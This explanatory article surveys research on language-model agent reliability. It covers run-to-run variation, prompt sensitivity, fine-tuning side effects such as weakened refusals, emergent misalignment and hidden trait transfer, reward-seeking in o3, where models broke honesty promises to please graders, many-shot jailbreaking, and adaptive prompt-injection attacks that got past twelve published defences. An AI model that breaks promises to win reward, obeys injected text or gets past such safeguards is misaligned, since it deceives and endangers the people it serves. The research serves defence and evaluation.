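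The study has other limits. It included no attacks, and its two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of what agents do. Each τ-bench task counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The team used a single scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and other scaffolds might give different results. The team also found that agents could get GAIA answers from a file in their working directory or from online copies of the benchmark, and blocked these routes before the final runs.

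### Why identical runs differ

The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. This can happen because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

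A language model adds up many numbers for each token, in an order that depends on how the hardware divides the work and how many other requests the server is processing. Because of rounding, a different order can produce slightly different sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these tiny differences can change which one the model ranks higher. An agent might then open a different web page or ask the customer a different question, and end up with a different result.

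Some of the variation in the Princeton study probably comes from temperature settings. Six of the 15 models are trained to reason before they answer, and users cannot set their temperature, so the team left them on their providers' default settings. Their runs may include ordinary random sampling, which complicates comparisons with models at temperature zero. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, in which case the study overestimates how consistent they would be at that setting.

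Other repeated tests have found large differences between runs. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment and ran each three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed outright on at least one run, so a single successful run would have placed them among the best. The study also cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which, in 83% of cases, a ranking based on one run reversed the order of at least one pair of models relative to a ranking based on the majority result of three runs.

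In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three attempts each at 100 programming tasks. Stability across attempts differed considerably between the models. The team examined 243 failed attempts by hand and found that the models usually located the faulty code but often chose a poor strategy for repairing it. Some of the recorded failures were correct repairs that the automatic tests had rejected.

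### Small changes to the prompt

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, studied nearly identical prompts. They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and expanded each prompt into a set of ten. Some versions reword the request, while others add a harmless extra instruction or change the requirement slightly, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a set only if it passes all ten.

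GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts. Its score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%, when it had to pass whole sets, but it was still the most reliable of the 46 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had a 54.7% drop in its score. The rankings also changed, with Google's Gemma 3 27B rising from 17th on the original prompts to 7th on whole sets.

Some drop is inevitable when a model must pass all ten prompts in a set. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It actually passed all ten about 78% of the time, which suggests that its failures cluster on particular requests. The measure also does not separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs, since random variation in one answer can fail the whole set.

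In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues varied only the word limit. They gave 48 prompts to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and asked for answers of at least, at most or around a given number of words, in steps of ten from 50 to 800. Raising the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail, although any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second. The most effective remedy they tried was to generate several answers and reject the bad ones. With this method, the small Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest open model in their comparison.

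The position of an instruction can matter more than its wording, at least for small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In one test, they moved the instruction away from the question and put it before the text the model had to classify. This lowered accuracy for all five models by 6 to 47 percentage points on both benchmarks with single-sentence inputs. Llama 3.2 3B sorted 75% of news items correctly before the change and 28% after it, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

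The same change had little effect on two reasoning benchmarks. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a short sentence on its own leaves it unclear whether the model should classify the text or continue it, but they did not test this. Model size did not reliably predict robustness in their sample. On film reviews, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, and 50 points for Mistral 7B, with almost twice as many. These results do not show how models larger than those in the sample behave.

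Karmakar and Chatterjee also found a fault in their own scoring. When they asked models to reason step by step on a set of science questions, measured accuracy fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Most of the drop disappeared when they changed the scoring program, which had looked for the answer in the wrong place. Scoring errors can therefore make a model seem more sensitive to a prompt than it is.

### Errors on easy tasks

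The owner of an email assistant could plan around failures if they happened only on difficult requests. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested whether models make more errors on tasks that people consider harder. The study covered 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical changes to a text, each with 15 wordings. Human participants estimated how hard the tasks were. The researchers then classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant (a refusal or any text that does not answer the question).

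Accuracy fell as tasks got harder for people, so people's expectations were a useful guide, but the models were not reliable even on easy tasks. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest tasks right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Models fine-tuned to follow instructions avoided far fewer questions than base models and gave more wrong answers instead. They did not become noticeably more cautious as questions got harder. In a second study, participants who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as difficult.

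The study's title is open to dispute because the larger, fine-tuned models were right more often and less sensitive to wording, and the Princeton study counts both as reliability. The base models' "avoidance" was often text that failed to answer the question, which is hardly caution. Zhou and colleagues noted that fine-tuned models were more likely to produce "I don't know" responses, but not often enough to offset the overall decline in avoidance. They also acknowledge that most participants were not experts and that the study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning.

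Zhou and colleagues later collected examples from newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when given the scrambled letters of "yummy". It also spent more than 100 seconds on some very hard problems and then gave a wrong answer without indicating that it could not solve them. Because the examples were hand-picked, they show that such failures still occurred but not how often.

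Later experiments had more mixed results. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, altered well-known puzzles to make them trivial. Models that solved the originals tended to fail on the easy versions, often in ways that suggested they were recalling the original. This fits McCoy and colleagues' prediction that familiar text can lead a model to the wrong answer. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in word puzzles, models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easily. Puzzle difficulty was more similar between models than between any model and people.

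Human difficulty still helps predict model accuracy. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models were generally more accurate on items that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human attempts had missed. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses mathematics questions from a national examination and the error rates of the students who took it. It found that extra computing time changed both how many questions models solved and which ones. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that human and model difficulty diverge more as models become better at reasoning.

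In some fields, errors occur where people would expect them. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy, and the remaining errors were mostly in questions about probability and in areas where scientific knowledge is still changing. Different models made the same mistakes on the hardest questions, so asking a second model would not have exposed them.

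Models' ability to admit ignorance has been harder to improve than their accuracy. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at declining unanswerable questions, and that training models to reason made them worse at it, though it improved their answers to other questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked about concepts that do not exist and found that, within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were generally better at declining to answer up to 14 billion weights, but the 32-billion version invented far more answers. In *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025), Moros-Daval, a co-author of the *Nature* study, proposes setting a confidence threshold below which the system replies "I don't know". That would work only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and this property has improved least consistently in the Princeton data.

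### Whether better models would make these measures redundant

Until agents solve every task, two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how manageable their failures are. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, since an agent that solves every task is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully state full confidence every time. But they argue that raising accuracy is not enough for now, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep introducing harder ones.

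If an agent's average accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy, it can lie anywhere from 0.36, if every task succeeds on 80% of runs, to 1, if the agent always solves the same 80% of tasks. Measuring consistency separately is therefore very informative at 80% accuracy, but it adds little at 99%, where the score must be at least 0.96. The Brier score also rises with accuracy. An agent that always reports its true average success rate as its confidence scores 0.84 at 80% accuracy and 0.99 at 99%, even though it cannot identify its mistakes in either case. The metrics are thus less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intended.

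A model that is accurate on one set of prompts can be less accurate when the prompts are reworded, as GPT-5's fall from 95.9% to about 78% shows. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent acting alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They doubt that LLM agents are on track to reach that accuracy.

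They acknowledge that they could be wrong, since agents would reach 100% reliability within about three years if it kept rising in a straight line. But they expect progress to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The data are still too limited to show which forecast is right, since the trend covers only two years of releases and two benchmarks.

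## Experiments on how fine-tuning and in-context examples change behaviour

The Princeton team varied the task without changing the models. Companies that use a model often adapt it by fine-tuning it on their own data or by putting instructions and examples in the prompt. Both methods can alter behaviour unrelated to the intended change. Researchers look for these side effects by adapting a model for one purpose and testing it on something else.

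### Safety training that later fine-tuning weakens

The early experiments measured how fine-tuning affects refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public service, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following datasets with no harmful content also weakened refusals, though less, so a company could damage a model's safeguards without meaning to.

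Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for why fine-tuning can weaken refusals in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained models with their base models token by token and found that the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of an answer to a harmful request. A refusal tends to open with a stock phrase, and the rest follows from it. Further fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens most, so it can remove the opening phrase while leaving most other behaviour intact. When the team penalised changes to these tokens during fine-tuning, models could still learn new tasks but kept more of their refusals.

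### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also have much broader effects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected to show the effect, and about 6% on a larger set the team had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

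The team also trained two control models, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested, for example for a computer security class. Neither showed much misalignment, so insecure code alone did not cause the effect. The effect seemed to depend on the assistant giving insecure code to a user who had not asked for it.

A weakness of the secure-code control is that the secure and insecure models were trained on different questions as well as different answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which collects 49 datasets from this literature, reports that the two training sets share less than 5% of their prompts.

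Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used better-matched controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time, then gave them 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, such as one asking what they would do as ruler of the world. The team counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

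The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Training on wrong answers in any of the eight domains caused broad misalignment, and more than training on insecure code did. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, although the difference may come partly from scoring. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the grader classed as incoherent. Because subtly wrong answers also cause misalignment, a company cannot count on spotting dangerous training data by skimming it.

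Safety training made little difference to these results. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the standard one. Misalignment also appeared when the team trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. In that experiment, the version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the version with it.

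### Personas as an explanation

A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that o3-mini learned a malicious character in detail from the grader's rewards. They suggest that the model had already learned about such characters in pre-training, and that rewarding bad answers made one of them more active. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models.

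The team tested this explanation in GPT-4o by searching for patterns of internal activity that grew stronger after training on wrong answers. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Adding it to the original model's internal activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made them rarer.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated this kind of test on four open models. Strengthening a single pattern raised a normal model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%. A search of a million web pages for text that activated these patterns found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. One possible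 reason is that the questions and answers taught the models how the assistant behaves, while the stories taught them only that villains exist.

These personas resemble the ill-behaved component in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. But the theorem assumes that this component behaves badly after every prompt, whereas the fine-tuned models still answer many questions normally.

### How common the effect is

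Researchers have measured higher rates of misaligned answers in open models than Betley's team did in GPT-4o. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models on 168 prompts outside their training domains. The misalignment rate was 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.

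The studies use different questions and judges, so these figures do not show that open models are more vulnerable than GPT-4o. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that holds more widely, developers might be able to predict which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly.

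Low rates of misaligned answers after fine-tuning are hard to interpret, because training on harmless data can produce similar ones. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, fine-tuned models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after the aesthetic training and 4.5% after the scatological training. Another study had reported 4.0% after training on explicitly misaligned code.

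*Position* concludes that harmless data can also cause emergent misalignment. Alternatively, the judge may be misclassifying a few per cent of answers from any model whose style has become unusual. Either way, a rate of about 5% is weak evidence that malicious data had a special effect unless the study includes a well-matched control. Judge errors of that size could not explain the rise from 0% to 40.7% in Llama.

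Most of the datasets in these experiments are also synthetic. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own flawed records may therefore be at less risk than the experiments with synthetic data suggest.

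Removing harmful-looking text from the training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made a copy of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on Betley's insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned.

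Such traits can also survive repeated copying. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) started with a model trained on text about owls and passed the trait through number data down a chain of models, each learning from the one before. The trait appeared in 56% of answers from the first generation and 21% from the tenth, compared with none of 300 answers from the original untrained model. A probe of the models' internal signals still read about half as high in the tenth generation as in the first teacher, so the trait seemed weaker when measured by counting answers than by the probe.

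### A friendlier tone and more errors

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even when the training data contain no wrong answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the model's replies to be warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models, with 8 to 70 billion weights, on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

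Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 points on general knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so the average increase was large in relative terms. The study's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

The effect was larger when users seemed vulnerable. When a message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher on the same questions without personal remarks. When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. People often soften unpleasant truths to protect a relationship, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that a warm style conflicts with honesty in models for a similar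 reason.

Several controls support the conclusion that warmth itself was responsible:

- On broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test.
- The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so they had not simply lost their safety training.
- Warm answers were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
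- Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.

The researchers also used a system prompt, a set of instructions that an operator places before a conversation, to ask two of the open models to be warm. Errors rose again, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. A change in tone can reduce accuracy whether it comes from fine-tuning or from the prompt. The owner of an email assistant who made it friendlier would need to repeat the accuracy tests, preferably on messages from upset or mistaken customers, because a standard benchmark would probably not reveal the problem.

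### Traits that reinforcement learning spreads

Reinforcement learning scores only the model's output, so any way of getting a high score can become more common, including ways the developer did not intend. One possibility is reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it predicts the grader will reward.

Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developer's intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership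 valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. If the two copies then behaved differently, their beliefs about the grader must have influenced them.

The researchers taught these beliefs by fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt. Many of the claims were implausible, so the model might not have believed them from a prompt alone. It might also have recognised the prompt as a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

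Researchers tested how beliefs about a grader affected saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The corresponding rates for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

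The team found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the documents described harmless preferences about programming style. Later versions sided more often with the grader against users or developers. The balance changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, which suggests that training had increased the model's sensitivity to graders in particular. In another experiment, versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

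None of the o3 versions had received safety training, so these rates do not describe the product that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect, so reinforcement learning does not always produce measurable reward-seeking. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why.

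Some theorists suspect that training on more varied tasks favours working out what the grader rewards over learning tricks that work on only one task. If all 1,000 practice attempts in a run come from one task, a trick specific to that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If they come from 100 tasks, each such trick can earn a reward only about ten times, while working out what the grader rewards can earn one on every attempt.

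*Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model of this idea. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominant. The boundary between the conditions where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability requires about the same multiple of extra variety to offset it. Developers usually add variety to help a model generalise better, but if this analysis is right, doing so could also make reward-seeking more likely.

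Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it in actual reinforcement learning runs.

Reinforcement learning can also change how a model writes its reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies training that rewards answers a program can check, and proves that it places no limit on how far the language of the reasoning can drift from normal usage. Supervised fine-tuning limits this drift because the model has to imitate given text. In the experiments, drift appeared when models learned reasoning tasks that were new to them, but not when the base model could already produce the required behaviour.

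### Examples in the prompt

In-context examples can strongly change a model's behaviour, but only within the conversation. Anwar's team showed that altering a single example could force any output from the simplest of their small transformers. In experiments on full language models, misleading examples also changed answers, but less completely.

*How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested open models such as Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral by including examples of bad answers in their prompts. The tests covered eight kinds of failure, including factual errors, stereotypes and agreement with false claims. Larger models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be more susceptible, while models with specific safety training were less susceptible. The prompts also contained text that encouraged the bad answer, so the study does not isolate the effect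 of the examples.

It makes sense that larger models would be more susceptible, because learning a task from good examples and picking up bad behaviour from bad ones depend on the same ability. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which measured how the effect grows with the number of examples. If *p* is the probability of a harmful answer after *n* examples of harmful behaviour, their results approximately followed a power law,

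−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*a*),

where *C* sets how unlikely the answer is after one example and *a* sets how quickly further examples change that. Suppose that *C* is 10 and *a* is 0.5. The probability is about 0.005% after one example, 14% after 25 and 37% after 100. A test with only a few examples would suggest that the model was safe.

Safety training mainly increased *C* and left *a* about the same. If *C* doubles in the illustration above, an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. This is better protection than Wolf's formula suggests, since in that formula making bad behaviour much rarer adds only a sentence or two to the attack. But no value of *C* rules out the behaviour if the model accepts long enough prompts. The effects of good and bad examples also followed similar curves, which makes it hard to remove one effect without harming the other.

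Both studies used models that are now several generations old. The form of the relationship is more likely to hold for newer models than the values of *C* and *a*, which depend on the model and its safety training.

### Fine-tuning that makes behaviour more robust

Good behaviour can generalise from fine-tuning, as bad behaviour can. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and after 200 harmless examples it no longer showed misalignment in their tests. Harmless data on unrelated subjects could also reverse the misalignment.

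Developers may be able to remove the cause of unwanted changes in behaviour. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data, described work by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire predicted how a stage of training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual training examples, and tested corrections that kept the model's other improvements.

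Fine-tuning can also make a specific failure rarer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens in a way that does not leak information. Leaky comparisons were so rare, even before fine-tuning, that 2,000 attempts usually included none. The team needed a few hundred thousand attempts in total to confirm that fine-tuning had made them rarer.

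Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked whether a larger model can inherit robustness from a smaller one that provides its training labels. They used Pythia models, with 14 million weights for the teacher and 410 million for the student, and gave them classification tasks. To make a model robust against attacks, they trained it on both ordinary and manipulated inputs, with the objective

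(1 − *λ*) × loss on ordinary inputs + *λ* × loss on manipulated inputs.

A larger *λ* gives more weight to the manipulated inputs.

When only the teacher had this training, its accuracy under attack rose from 71% to 78%. The student also improved but did not overtake its teacher. When both had the training, the student became more robust than the teacher, and ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%. With a larger teacher of 70 million weights, the student was no longer more robust than the teacher. Privacy did not transfer from teacher to student in any version of the experiment. Even when both models had privacy training, an attacker could extract 26% of the tested training text from the student and 14% from the teacher.

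These models are thousands of times smaller than a commercial assistant, and they only sorted inputs into categories. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, gives stronger evidence about assistants. The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. They then compared this model with one trained the same amount on the standard mixture alone.

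The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and related behaviour, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The model improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. In a narrower experiment, all the added conversations concerned health, yet the model also improved on tests of deception and of cheating in code. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, where bad advice in one domain makes behaviour worse in others.

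After both models were fine-tuned on unsafe medical answers, the one with beneficial training still scored better on the alignment tests. It was also more resistant to prompts designed to push it towards harmful behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues say they have not yet isolated the source of this resistance.

OpenAI has not released the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own version in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They reproduced the main results, including greater resistance to prompts that assign a harmful persona, on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The effect was much weaker on two other open models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, and that newer models have less room for improvement. A developer therefore cannot assume that beneficial training will work equally well on another model.

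## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test a model's defence is to replay a fixed list of known attacks and count how many still succeed. A defence that stops every attack on the list can still fail against real attackers, because they change attacks that don't work.

### The lesson from image classifiers

For years, researchers published defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Other researchers kept breaking these defences with variants of simple, known attacks, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered images learned to resist those images but not new ones. Training made classifiers meaningfully robust only when it computed new worst-case alterations throughout, and only against the kinds of alteration it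 used. Adding a separate detector for altered images did not solve the problem, because an attacker could search for an image that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that research on language models has overlooked this lesson. Most tests of LLM defences reuse old attack prompts or briefly run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. Such programs are also less effective against language models than against image classifiers, because they can adjust an image by tiny amounts in a calculated direction but must change text at least one token at a time, and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. People still find attacks that programs miss, so a defence may pass an automated test only because the attack was weak.

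### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, generally following the test procedures that the defences' developers had used. Each attack repeats a cycle of proposing text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. The team used four methods:

- Gradient attacks use the model's weights to calculate which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains another language model to write attacks and rewards it for progress.
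- Search attacks have a language model rewrite promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team chose the attack methods that seemed most likely to work. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

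Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. They fail when the injected text presents the attacker's task as part of the user's, because emphasising the user's task then doesn't exclude the attacker's task. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds a prompt optimised against known attacks. New attacks found through reinforcement learning defeated it 98% of the time.

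Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed benchmark, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks on the other two succeeded in every case tested. As with image classifiers, training on attacks collected beforehand did not make the models resistant to new ones.

Four more defences are filters that try to detect injections: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate mail. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

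The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Attackers could defeat both defences without learning the secret, by using text that passed the check and still redirected the model during the real task. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it.

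Eight of the defences were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injections. The table shows the results on two models for all of them except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a fine-tuned model.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
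|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who added any of these defences to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the fixed attack would see a perfect score, but the score would have been the same without the defence. Protect AI and PIGuard also almost halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

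### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an attacker would need. Even so, many of the attacks took little effort. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, which anyone with an account could make. However, the search had access to the agent's responses and, in the tests of filters, the filter's confidence score, neither of which is visible to a stranger who emails someone else's assistant.

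The human contest shows that a defence can make attacks much harder without stopping them. On one task with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. That is a large improvement against an attacker who gets one attempt, but 250 independent attempts at 0.4% would give a 63% chance of at least one success. PromptGuard seemed to make attacks easier on another task, where the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. These comparisons are rough because the contestants' skill varied widely and they may have reused attacks that had worked without the defence.

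People and the search attack both tried the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the defences faced different benchmarks and attacks. The study also left out systems that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, since most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them. Its conclusion therefore does not extend to defences that separate data from instructions by design.

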